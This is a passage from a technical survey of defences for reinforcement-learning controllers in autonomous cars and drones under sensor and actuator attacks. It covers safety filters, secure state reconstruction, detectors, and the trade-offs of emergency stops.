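- The learner knows the reward and safety functions, and every episode starts in the same state and has the same length.
- The dynamics, both policies and both functions are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the input can change the output only by a proportionate amount.
- Noise is independent from step to step and rarely large.
- The learned model is calibrated, so its stated uncertainty covers the true dynamics with high probability, and this uncertainty shrinks fast enough.

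Several of these assumptions fit driving poorly. A crash makes the safety score jump, so the safety function is not Lipschitz unless designers smooth it. The bounds also contain a constant C raised to the power of the episode length. C is at least about 2 for a car, because its position and speed carry over from one step to the next, and even for the 30-step left turn, 2³⁰ is over a billion. The result shows that violations eventually become rare on average, but it gives no useful estimate of when. The violation total also counts shortfalls against the attacker that the algorithm picked in each episode, which may not be the worst attacker.

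The experiments cover only CartPole and Pendulum, two small balancing tasks, and compare RHC-UCRL with a version that has no safety constraint. RHC-UCRL kept its cost under the limit on both tasks, though it sacrificed some reward on Pendulum to do so. The unconstrained version persistently exceeded the limit. Pendulum does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because its cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a fixed height.

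When a safety limit must hold in the worst case, a policy that uses only the current state can be worse than one that remembers how much safety it has already collected, as Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) proved in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*. A two-part car trip shows why. Driving a part fast earns 1 point for reward and 0 for safety, and driving it slowly earns 0 for reward and 1 for safety. The expected safety total must be at least 1. In the first part, an attacker can set the probability that the car drives fast anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. In the second part, the car chooses its own speed.

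A car without memory has to allow for the first part being fast 70 per cent of the time, so it must drive the second part slowly with probability 0.7. Its worst-case reward is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A car with memory drives the second part slowly if the first was fast, and fast if the first was slow. Its safety total and reward are both 1, whatever the attacker does.

Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining safety requirement to the state. They also show that a policy can meet the limit exactly against an attacker that fixes its choices in advance, but break it against one that reacts during the episode. In a robust problem without a limit, both kinds of attacker lead to the same best worst-case value.

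### Steering attacks on three driving systems

Evidence on cars comes mostly from one motorway scene in the CARLA simulator. In *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a car travelling at 16 m/s has to overtake six vehicles travelling at 6 m/s. A learned attacker adds a bounded error to the steering to try to cause a side collision. It acts mainly while the car is passing another vehicle, and it does not alter the throttle or brake, so the car can still slow down.

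The study compares three ways to build the driver. A modular system plans a path and follows it with a conventional feedback controller. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images into commands. A feature-fused system also uses a network, but its inputs are eight numbers from the modular system's planning and control, such as the car's speed and the angle between the car and its path. All three completed 30 runs without a collision when nobody attacked them.

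Steering in this set-up responds gradually:

$$\text{steer}_t = 0.9\,\text{steer}_{t-1} + 0.1\,(\Delta_t + \delta_t)$$

Here Δ is the driver's adjustment and δ the attacker's error, each at most 1 in size. A single false command can move the steering by only a tenth of full lock, but a constant error builds up. If the driver doesn't correct it, it reaches 61 per cent of full lock after nine steps, which is about as long as the attacks took. *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, reports similar tests in which successful attacks caused a collision after 0.87 seconds on average with the end-to-end driver and 1.14 seconds with the modular one. Both times are shorter than the 1.25 seconds that the paper gives as the best human reaction time in complex conditions, so a person behind the wheel would typically react too late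 to prevent the collision.

No architecture did best at every error size, so the choice between them evidently depends on how large an error the designer expects. The modular system barely deviated under small errors, because its feedback controller corrects them immediately, but it was highly vulnerable to large ones. The end-to-end system drove less precisely under little or no attack but withstood strong attacks better. The feature-fused system stayed stable up to a threshold, then got sharply worse. In the earlier tests, the modular system did better overall, with most attacks succeeding once the average error reached about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the end-to-end system. That gap is small, and with ten runs per attack size, I would not be surprised if more runs changed it.

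Adversarial training, which fine-tuned the end-to-end driver on attacked runs, improved its driving under attack but worsened it otherwise. Keeping the original network and adding a second one for attacked driving avoided that loss but still required knowledge of the attack. The 2025 study's path-correction system combines the architectures. The modular feedback controller drives all the time, and a detector switches on a learned correction when the car's motion departs from what a simple vehicle model predicts. The detector may miss small errors, but the feedback controller handles those well.

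Wu and colleagues report that this cuts the deviation from the planned path by up to 78 per cent under attack. Deviation is not the same as collisions, since a small error beside another car can matter more than a large one on an empty road. The result also covers steering alone. (Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL against commands injected on the vehicle's network.)

### How large an error a car can cancel

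A policy can cancel an error added to its commands only with the actuator range it isn't already using. If a car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and needs 4 m/s² to avoid the vehicle ahead, it can offset an attack that reduces its braking by up to 4 m/s².

*Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (Vyas and Dey, 2025) looks for this limit in a simulated electric car that follows another. The attacker falsifies the acceleration that the lead car reports by radio and the reading of a current sensor in the battery. Both attacks produce a wrong acceleration without touching the actuator directly. A PPO agent adds a correction of between −10 and +10 m/s² to the command. It kept the gap safe for false accelerations of up to 15 m/s² and current errors of up to 40 amperes, but its correction was stuck at −10 m/s² during the larger attacks.

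A correction of 10 m/s² leaves 5 m/s² of a 15 m/s² error, which the ordinary following controller offsets by letting the gap shrink. In the published equations, the controller responds with 0.7 m/s² for each metre of gap error, so at a steady speed the gap settles 5/0.7 = 7.1 metres below its target. The target is 5 metres plus 0.6 seconds of travel. At 20 m/s, the gap is 9.9 metres instead of 17. At 10 m/s, it is 3.9 metres instead of 11, which is less than the 5 metres the car should keep even at a standstill. Vyas and Dey used one speed profile, and the limit would probably be lower in slow traffic.

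Once an attack is too strong to cancel, the reward gives the agent little reason to keep the damage small. The agent receives 10 points when the gap is within a metre of its target and −1,000 otherwise, so a gap two metres short scores the same as a collision. A penalty that grew with the shortfall would fix this. A plausibility check on the radio message would also stop the largest attacks earlier, since ordinary cars cannot accelerate at 15 m/s².

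### Tuned to one attacker

Wang, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a 2023 secure vehicle controller because its designers trained it against only one learned attacker. Nobody knows how it performs against attacks of a different size, frequency or pattern, and a real defender rarely knows the attacker's model. Wang and colleagues did not test the controller against other attacks, so they have not shown that it fails against them.

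An earlier method from the group behind that controller suggests that the worry is justified. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks*, treat bounded false commands as part of an ordinary Markov decision process and train a policy with a version of SAC that includes a Lyapunov condition. They tested it on a simulated satellite and a robot arm. Unlike most work in this area, the paper offers a proof of stability, which bounds the expected squared distance from the target:

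$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x(k)\rVert^2\big] \le \eta\,\lVert x(0)\rVert^2\,\varphi^k, \qquad 0<\varphi<1$$

This bound can't hold for every bounded attack. If the satellite starts on target, the right side is zero, so the bound requires it to stay there. But a policy that depends only on the current state always issues the same command there, which cancels only one size of error. The bound can hold for an attack that fades to zero near the target, or for a constant attack that the policy has already learned to offset. Any other attack will push the satellite off target, at least briefly.

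The practical remedy is to train new attackers against the finished controller, as Ma and colleagues did with their steering policy, and to include error sizes and patterns that were absent from the controller's training.

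## Recovering the true state and filtering unsafe commands

Adversarial training teaches a policy to cope with bad data. An engineer can instead add a module that works out the true state from the sensor readings, and a safety filter that corrects unsafe commands. Networks trained to recover a drone's state have done well in tests but come with no guarantees. Safety filters have guarantees, but these hold only if the engineer knows how the vehicle moves and the attacker has not tampered with too many of its sensors.

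### A student that learns from a better-informed teacher

A simulator offers information that no real drone has. The engineers launch the attack themselves, so they know which sensor is false, by how much and for how long. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, use this knowledge to train a drone controller:

1. A *teacher* network receives the drone's 12 readings (position, orientation and their rates of change) together with the details of the attack. It compresses them into a code of 20 numbers, with an uncertainty for each.
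2. PPO trains the flight policy on this code alone, without the raw readings.
3. A *student* network receives only the last 200 sets of readings and learns to produce the same code as the teacher.
4. In flight, the student replaces the teacher, and the policy stays unchanged.

The teacher has enough information to undo the attack. If the satellite receiver puts the drone at 45 metres and the attack details give an error of −5, the true position is 50 metres. The student has to infer the same thing from history, for example from a reported position that drifts while the measured speed stays at zero. Its training minimises

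$$\lVert \ell_S - \ell_T \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi(\ell_S) - \pi(\ell_T) \rVert^2 + \text{attack classification error}$$

where ℓ_S and ℓ_T are the two codes. The middle term compares the actions that the policy chooses from them, because a small error in the code can sometimes change the action a lot.

The student can't recover information that is missing from the readings. If a history fits two possible true states equally well, the student minimizes the first term by outputting the average of their codes, which may not describe either state.

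Dash and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated quadcopter, falsifying the readings from one sensor at a time. For example, the position error drifted by up to 20 metres, and the gyroscope error oscillated by up to 90 degrees. A mission succeeded if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal. The table gives success and crash rates as percentages. HRP switches between a learned policy and a conventional stabilising controller, and RARL trains a policy against a learned attacker.

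| Attacked sensor | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 40 / 50 | 82 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Gyroscope | 32 / 60 | 78 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| Accelerometer | 30 / 50 | 80 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| Magnetometer | 62 / 15 | 92 / 0 | 94 / 0 |
| Optical flow (camera-based speed) | 46 / 30 | 83 / 0 | 90 / 0 |

ARMOR's lead over RARL is only about five points on average, and the paper doesn't report how many flights each rate is based on. The failures under the position attack are also puzzling, because ARMOR strayed about 0.1 metres from its ideal path, yet 13 per cent of missions missed a target 5 metres in radius. Those flights may have run out of time.

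The stronger evidence for ARMOR comes from attacks that grow slowly or were absent from training. When the position error grew gradually, ARMOR completed 80.7 per cent of missions without a crash, while RARL completed 63.2 per cent and crashed in 18.4 per cent. After training on position attacks alone, ARMOR completed 60 per cent of missions under gyroscope attacks and never crashed, while RARL completed none and crashed in 60 per cent. After training on gyroscope attacks and testing on position attacks, ARMOR completed 70 per cent and crashed in 5 per cent, while RARL completed 5 per cent and crashed in 70 per cent. Adding false accelerometer readings to the unfamiliar attack lowered ARMOR's success rate to between 50 and 55 per cent and raised its crash rate to between 8 and 10 per cent.

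ARMOR also needed about half as many training steps as RARL to reach a similar reward. But all the attacks tested followed preset patterns, and the experiments included neither a real drone nor an attacker trained against the finished student.

### Mission rules for a recovery policy

A year earlier, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) built *SpecGuard*, which takes over only after an alarm. They object to landing as the default response to an attack, because the drone may come down somewhere dangerous or within the attacker's reach. They also criticise earlier recovery methods for preventing a crash but ignoring the mission's other limits. In one of their tests, such a method stopped a nosedive, but the drone then flew at 15 metres when the mission required at least 25.

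SpecGuard turns these limits into a reward. Its 12 rules include staying at least 5 metres from obstacles and within 10 metres of the planned route. If f is the distance from the route and a = 10 is the limit, the route rule earns

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(f-a)}} \;\text{ for } f<a, \qquad \rho = 0 \;\text{ for } f>a$$

With k = 1, the reward is almost 1 at 2 metres from the route and 0.73 at 9 metres, so it falls before the drone breaks the rule. The reward for the obstacle rule is a weaker warning because it is 1 at any distance above 5 metres and turns negative only below that, when the drone is already too close.

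Even without attacks, policies trained with the graded reward broke no rules in sets of 500 simulated missions, while those trained with a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for violation had a violation rate of about 25 per cent.

When a detector raises an alarm, a diagnosis module identifies which sensor is giving false readings. *State reconstruction* then replaces those readings with estimates calculated from the last trusted state, a model of the drone's motion and the remaining sensors. The recovery policy flies the drone on these estimates until the alarm clears. The policy is trained against a learned attacker, but reconstruction keeps the errors small enough for the policy to learn.

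Both parts were necessary in tests on a simulated drone and a simulated ground rover. A "violation" here means that the attack caused a rule violation it was meant to cause.

| Version | Violations |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 13.5% |
| Reconstruction with the vehicle's original controller | 60.4% |
| Recovery policy trained without reconstruction | 67.9% |

A good state estimate is therefore not enough on its own. The original controller overreacted under attack even when it received reconstructed data.

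SpecGuard completed 92.1 per cent of missions under large, sudden errors, while five earlier recovery methods completed between 37.5 and 46 per cent. Under gradual errors, it completed 90.4 per cent, and the earlier methods completed between 17 and 43 per cent. SpecGuard had no collisions. For the two best earlier methods under sudden errors, 81 per cent of failed recoveries ended in a collision, which is about 44 per cent of all missions.

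Dash and colleagues also tested SpecGuard on a real drone and a real rover, with 20 missions each. The drone completed 90 per cent of its missions and the rover completed all of them, and neither crashed. If the missions were independent, zero crashes in 40 missions is still consistent with a crash rate of up to about 7 per cent. The team altered the sensor readings in software, as most work in this area does, so the tests cover the vehicle's response but not the physical attack.

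SpecGuard relies on its detector both to notice attacks and to decide which past states to trust. If a slow attack goes unnoticed for ten seconds, the stored states may already be wrong. Reconstruction also becomes less accurate over time. Without satellite positioning, a speed error of 0.1 metres per second shifts the estimated position by 6 metres in a minute, more than the 5 metres the success test allows. SpecGuard assumes that only one sensor is false, and violations rose to 24 per cent when both satellite positioning and the gyroscope were false.

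ARMOR doesn't need a detector because its student runs all the time. The ARMOR paper doesn't compare the system with SpecGuard, and its position errors reached 20 metres, compared with 50 for SpecGuard, so their similar success rates don't show which is better.

### A trigger based on normal driving

For cars, *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts recovery when the readings no longer describe reasonable car-following. It uses a standard equation for a following car's acceleration to calculate how strongly that acceleration responds to the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed. Recovery begins as soon as any of these three sensitivities falls below its lowest value or rises above its highest value in attack-free simulations.

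The recovery policy learns by imitation instead of reinforcement. One network estimates the clean state from the last eight readings, and another learns to choose the next speed by copying simulated drivers. Part of the second network's training uses noisy examples so that it also works on imperfect estimates.

Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on a simulated ring road. To test the trigger, they ran each attack ten times. Every attack triggered recovery. Five did so within a tenth of a second, but when the attacker froze the car's own speed reading, recovery took 8.7 seconds on average to start. A frozen speed looks normal until the resulting error in the gap has grown. After recovery, the average gap error was between 0.2 and 0.4 metres.

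The trigger tests only whether readings are plausible, so an attacker could keep all three sensitivities within their ranges by always reporting a comfortable gap and matching speeds. The paper gives no false-alarm rate. Ranges that span every value in the calibration data produce no false alarms on that data, but real traffic will contain situations that the simulations did not.

### How a safety filter corrects a command

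Many safety filters judge commands with a *control barrier function* h, which gives every state a number that is at least 0 if the state is safe. A command passes if the next state satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The safety margin h may therefore shrink by at most a share α per step. With α = 0.1, a margin of 10 can fall to 9, then to 8.1, and so on, but never below zero. Among the commands that pass, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's:

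$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above}$$

Suppose the following car must keep a gap of at least 1.5 seconds of travel, so h = g − 1.5v. If the lead car holds its speed and the controller acts ten times a second, the equations of motion turn the condition into a limit on acceleration:

$$a \le \frac{\alpha h + 0.1\,\Delta v}{0.155}$$

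When a car travels at 20 metres per second, 32 metres behind another travelling at 18, h is 2 and Δv is −2. With α = 0.1, the acceleration limit is 0. If the policy commands +1 metre per second squared, the filter reduces it to 0.

The filter uses only the policy's command, so it works with any learned controller. *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues, 2023) derives a filter for heavy commercial vehicles that lets a learning agent explore freely within a collision-safe set of states. However, a filter protects only what h measures. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can enforce its constraint perfectly while other system variables grow without limit.

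### When the filter receives false data

If an attacker adds 10 metres to the reported gap, the filter calculates h = 12 instead of 2. The limit rises from 0 to about 6.5 metres per second squared, so the filter accepts the command of +1. If the policy keeps issuing that command, the true gap falls below 1.5 seconds of travel after about half a second, while the filter still calculates a comfortable margin. Once the car has slowed to 18 metres per second, the filter will accept a true gap of 17 metres where the rule requires 27.

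*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström, 2024) describes attacks that deactivate a safety filter by shifting the estimated state towards the middle of the safe region.

If the error has a known bound, a larger margin solves the problem. In the example, an engineer who knows that the reported gap is at most 10 metres too large can require 10 metres more. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives this type of guarantee for the true state, even though the controller has only an estimate of it. But if an attacker can report any gap, the error has no bound, and the filter needs other sensors.

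### How many sensors it takes

The defence is to compute every state consistent with the sensor readings and accept only commands that are safe in all of them. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker controls at most s of the vehicle's p sensors and can make them report anything. The attacker may know the whole system, including the defence, but can't switch to different sensors later.

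If an attacker corrupts at most s of the p sensors, at least p − s are correct. *Secure state reconstruction* checks every group of p − s sensors for a state that explains all their recent readings, and adds any such state to a list of candidates. The true state is always on the list because at least one group contains only correct sensors.

How long the list is depends on redundancy:

- If the sensors still determine the state after the loss of any s of them, the list is finite.
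- If they still determine it after the loss of any 2s, the list contains only the true state.

The number 2s appears because two candidate states are each consistent with p − s sensors, and these two groups must share at least p − 2s sensors. If the shared sensors alone determine the state, the two candidates must be the same.

Suppose, for example, that a car has three sensors that each measure its own speed. If one sensor is false, the two correct ones agree and a majority vote gives the true speed. If two are false and report the same wrong speed, the majority is wrong, and the car would need five sensors to outvote them. A filter that allows only commands that are safe at both reported speeds still keeps the car safe, provided that it can find such a command.

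In the table, the car is again doing 20 metres per second, 32 metres behind a car known to be doing 18.

| Speed readings (m/s) | False sensors assumed, at most | Candidate speeds | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 12 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 20, 12, 12 | 2 | 12, 20 | 0 |
| 20, 22, 22 | 2 | 20, 22 | −3.2 |
| 20, 28, 28 | 2 | 20, 28 | −12.9 |

In the second row, a majority vote would give 12 metres per second, and the filter would then permit any acceleration the car can produce. Accounting for both candidates keeps the limit at 0. In the third row, the attacker can make the car brake when it only needs to stop accelerating. In the last row, the required braking exceeds what ordinary brakes can deliver, so no command satisfies the condition.

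Checking every group also takes time. With 20 sensors of which 5 may be false, there are 15,504 groups, and the general problem is NP-hard. Tan and colleagues therefore calculate a single bound that covers all the candidates without listing them, which is much faster but produces more cautious commands.

### Flight tests of a secure filter

Real sensors are also noisy, so two correct readings rarely agree exactly. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) allow each correct sensor an error up to a known size. Each candidate state then becomes a small region, and the filter adds enough margin to cover it. They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe, assuming some command always satisfies the condition. They note that this assumption is hard to verify, and that under some attacks no controller can avoid the risk.

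The filter was tested on a quadcopter that had to stay in a square 6 metres wide. A real drone's motion is nonlinear, but its autopilot follows speed commands well, so the filter can treat the drone as a point that reaches each commanded speed after a short lag. The filter received two readings of position and two of speed along each horizontal axis, eight in total, and one of them could be false.

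With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square when the attacker froze a position reading, scaled it down to a quarter, or shifted it by 1.5 metres. It did not leave when the attacker added random noise. With the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there under all four attacks.

The redundancy rule may explain why the drone flew more cautiously on one side after the shift. The filter can discard a frozen position reading because it is inconsistent with a moving drone. But a reading shifted by a constant amount still fits the equations of motion, and with only two position readings the filter can't determine which is correct, so it has to keep both candidate positions inside the square.

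The tests were easier than a real attack in that the two sets of readings never disagreed by accident. The second set was an exact copy of the first, which the team then altered. The team also switched the secure filter on after the attack had begun, so the flights are more direct evidence that it can bring a drone back to safety than that it prevents the first violation. When no command met the condition, the drone received a command to hover, which works for a quadcopter in an empty test area but has no exact equivalent for a car in traffic.

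### A learned barrier for nonlinear motion

Finding a suitable h by hand is difficult for complicated vehicles. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to represent it. Their method allows nonlinear motion, but the engineer must know the equations of motion and list the possible attack patterns, each a set of sensors that may give false readings at the same time.

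For each pattern, the controller runs a Kalman filter that ignores the sensors on that pattern's list. It then looks for a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all the resulting estimates. If no such command exists, it takes each pair of estimates that disagree and compares them with the estimate from another Kalman filter, which ignores the suspect sensors of both patterns. The controller drops the estimate that lies too far from this third one. If a conflict remains, it drops the estimate that fits its own sensor readings worst.

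The robot is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 1 − ε under any pattern on the list. This guarantee requires that the remaining sensors can still track the state after the sensors in any two patterns are removed, which matches the 2s rule. It also requires the network's training error to reach zero on an infinitely fine grid of states.

In the CARLA simulator, a small robot with this controller steered around a pedestrian while an attacker falsified a position reading. A robot with a baseline controller, whose learned barrier did not account for attacks, hit the pedestrian. In a second simulation, a spacecraft with this controller kept a safe distance from a satellite, but the baseline failed.

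These tests are less demanding than they seem because both have only two attack patterns, and the sensors outside them are always correct. A controller that ignored every suspect sensor would have had a reliable estimate from the start, without a bank of filters. The method becomes useful when there are three or more patterns and every sensor appears in at least one, as with the three speed sensors. The spacecraft's training grid was also far from infinitely fine, with only four points along each of its six dimensions.

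### From drones to a driving policy

Tan and colleagues' sensor-counting guarantees apply to linear systems, and Zhang and colleagues' apply to nonlinear systems with known equations. Both allow for a learned policy, so the difficulty is modeling the rest of the system. For example, a car's own speed and its distance to the car ahead follow simple equations, but the lead driver's decisions do not. The filter therefore has to allow for the hardest braking the lead car might do, which means keeping longer gaps.

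Cameras and lidar don't fit the sensor model well either. The linear theory treats each reading as a fixed combination of the state variables plus an error. An object detector turns millions of pixels or points into a list of cars, and it can miss a car or report one that isn't there, even without an attack. Bounding its errors would require a guarantee about the detector, and neither group provides one.

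Counting sensors is also harder on a car. One striped pattern can mislead both cameras in a stereo pair, so they are not independent sensors of distance. The limit s should count all the sensors that a single attack can falsify, and a car with a dozen cameras may have far less redundancy than a dozen independent sensors would provide.

The thesis *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* comes closer to a practical system. It places a barrier filter on the throttle and brake commands of a learned driver and penalises the driver during training whenever the filter has to correct it. It reports better safety under disturbances, adversarial inputs and risky manoeuvres. Combining such a filter with secure state reconstruction would be a natural next step, but the vehicle might then brake for cars that aren't there. If the readings allow both a stationary car ahead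 and an empty lane, a filter that must keep the vehicle safe in both cases will brake. An attacker therefore can't cause a crash with the car ahead by hiding it from one sensor, but can stop the vehicle by adding a phantom car to one sensor's readings.

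## Choosing between a hard stop and continued driving under attack

If one phantom car can make a vehicle brake, designers have to decide how hard it should brake, where it should come to rest and whether it should stop at all. The vehicle must respond before anyone knows whether the alarm is true. It has five main options:

- A *hard stop* brakes to a standstill immediately, usually in the lane.
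- A planned stop takes the vehicle to a shoulder, an exit or a parking place first.
- A backup controller takes over and drives on more simply and cautiously.
- A *graded response* leaves the learned policy in control but corrects it more strongly as the estimated risk grows, for example with a speed cap.
- In a human takeover, someone in the vehicle or at a remote desk drives it or decides what it does next.

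Designers have to choose early between stopping and continued driving, because a car that must keep driving after a fault may need different working sensors, computers and actuators from one that only has to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) treats the choice between stopping and degraded driving as part of the vehicle's design.

A vehicle may also run several checks that disagree. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing agent that adopts the most cautious mode selected by any of its three checks. An emergency stop overrides reduced speed, which overrides normal driving. This protects against a fault that only one check detects, but it also means an attacker needs to trigger only one check to slow or stop the car.

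### What a minimal risk condition promises

Regulations require an automated vehicle that can no longer drive itself to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, warn that this condition is not necessarily a safe state, because it may be the best available and still carry an unreasonable risk.

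They also argue that a vehicle which stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the stop ends well. A hard stop therefore does not qualify. They cite the British guideline BSI Flex 1886, which calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

Where the vehicle stops matters as much as the decision to stop. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including malicious cyber attacks, and compares possible stopping places. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because other traffic is so much faster. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. On city streets the speed difference is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary cars.

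The rules contain little about what happens after the stop. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone, which is difficult after an attack. A phantom object that appears for three seconds leaves nothing for the self-check to detect, and a sensor that is still under attack may pass the check. A remote operator may not do much better, because the operator relies mainly on the stationary car's own sensors.

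Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself in places where its emergency manoeuvre would force this choice on the operator.

### Why stopping appeals to engineers

A stationary car can't drive into anything, and false observations lose most of their effect on it. The car can also stop without working out which sensor readings are false or what the attacker wants. At 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, braking at 8 metres per second squared brings it to rest in 12 metres and under two seconds. Engineers can check the stopping distance and time on a test track, whereas checking continued driving would mean testing it against every false observation in the perturbation set.

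A hard stop still depends on working brakes, so it fails against command injection unless the emergency brake has its own path to the wheels. A car that brakes without steering also leaves its lane on a bend.

A planned stop needs more preparation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews methods that compute a verified route to a safe stop while the car is driving normally. In one design, a supervisor switches from the normal planner to a safe-stop planner when satellite positioning fails. The stored route's reliability depends on the data used to compute it, so it helps most if the car computed it before the attack began and traffic hasn't changed much since. According to the review, showing that such guarantees hold for a real vehicle in a high-speed emergency stop is a significant challenge.

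### What a stop can cost

The closest test of a hard stop comes from remote driving, where many vehicles brake immediately if they lose their radio connection. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this from about 186,000 starting scenes based on recorded traffic on a straight urban road. They used two models of the human driver behind the braking vehicle, one of which brakes fully after a fixed reaction time. Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill led to high collision rates. They stress that the simulation shows such crashes are plausible but does not estimate how often they really happen.

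Suppose two cars are travelling at 14 metres per second, one second (14 metres) apart. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The rear car hits the front one at 10.6 metres per second, or 38 km/h. If the front car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared and the rear car still brakes at 8, the gap shrinks by about 5.4 metres and they don't collide. But the front car then needs 33 metres to stop instead of 12, which is much worse if the obstacle ahead is real.

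A hard stop can also injure people inside the vehicle. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test vehicles in 2024 and 2025. Zoox test drivers blamed some of the hard braking on false detections. In another case, a Waymo braked for real children, and the test driver needed 175 days off work. We can't calculate an injury rate from these reports without knowing the number of hard stops.

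Stopped vehicles can also obstruct other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects incidents in which robotaxis avoided a collision but blocked the road. About ten stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and could not clear the street. In Austin in 2026, one reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. None of these incidents was reported as an attack, but an attacker could block roads in the same way by triggering stops on purpose.

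Such an attack would need little effort for its effect. A few seconds of false lidar points could leave a car stationary until an operator clears it, and the attacker could choose a tunnel or a junction. (SpecGuard's designers object to emergency landing for a similar reason.)

### A thousand false stops for every true one

Attacks are presumably rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an attacker strikes on one trip in 100,000, and the detector catches 95 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary trips. In 100,000 trips, the expected numbers are

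$$\text{true alarms} = 1 \times 0.95 = 0.95, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 99{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000$$

The detector would cause about 1,050 false stops for every true one. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real attack rate, but false stops would greatly outnumber true ones unless attacks were far more common or false alarms far rarer. Catching every attack would barely change this ratio. For false stops to be no more common than true ones, the detector could raise a false alarm on at most about one trip in 105,000.

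Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per trip is hard to achieve. A detector that checks ten times a second makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute trip, so if errors are independent, it must average fewer than one false alarm per million checks.

The ratio also limits how dangerous the response may be. Even if every attack would otherwise cause a crash and a hard stop always prevented it, the stops would do more good than harm only if fewer than one in about 1,050 false stops caused an equally serious crash. A brief, gentle speed reduction is much easier to justify at that rate of false alarms.

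Requiring a second detector to confirm the alarm before a hard stop greatly reduces false stops. If the second detector is independent and has the same error rates, 100,000 trips produce 0.90 true stops and 10 false ones, or about 11 false stops for each true one. The vehicle could slow gently after the first alarm and stop after the second. A second check helps less if both detectors use the same sensor, because one false reading can then cause errors in both.

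None of this covers an attacker who wants the vehicle to stop. Even if the detector correctly detects the attack, a hard stop achieves the attacker's goal.

### What detectors cannot promise

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a particularly difficult attack. A man-in-the-middle attacker controls the vehicle and sends its controller fabricated readings that look normal. The controller has no model of the vehicle, only the Q function it learned in training. Their detector computes the following deviation after every step:

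$$\hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s')$$

Here s′ is the next state that the controller believes it has reached. If the vehicle behaves as it did in training, the deviations for each pair of state and action average out close to zero. An attacker with a slightly wrong model of the vehicle shifts that average. Let Φ be the smallest such shift over all pairs, ε̄ an upper bound on the error in the learned Q, and f the share of time under attack. The method guarantees detection without false alarms, with high probability, if

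$$f\,\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε̄ = 0.1, detection is guaranteed only if a continuous attack shifts the average by more than 0.4, or by more than 4 if the attack is active a tenth of the time. The detector may still catch smaller shifts. An attacker can therefore avoid guaranteed detection by attacking rarely, as the best-timed driving attacks do. If the attacker's model is perfect, Φ is zero and detection is never guaranteed.

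The guarantee also requires ever more observations of each pair, while a crash may take two seconds.

Rani and Franceschetti prove that, with any detector, the controller's training time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's. Their method achieves proportional growth, with a factor of (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. Their experiment used γ = 0.4 and a random walk over 11 positions, for which the factor is about 9. At γ = 0.99 it is about 4 million. The formula omits a constant, so these figures are not numbers of trips, but comparing them shows how much the experiment differs from a controller that plans several seconds ahead.

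### A trusted backup for an untrusted policy

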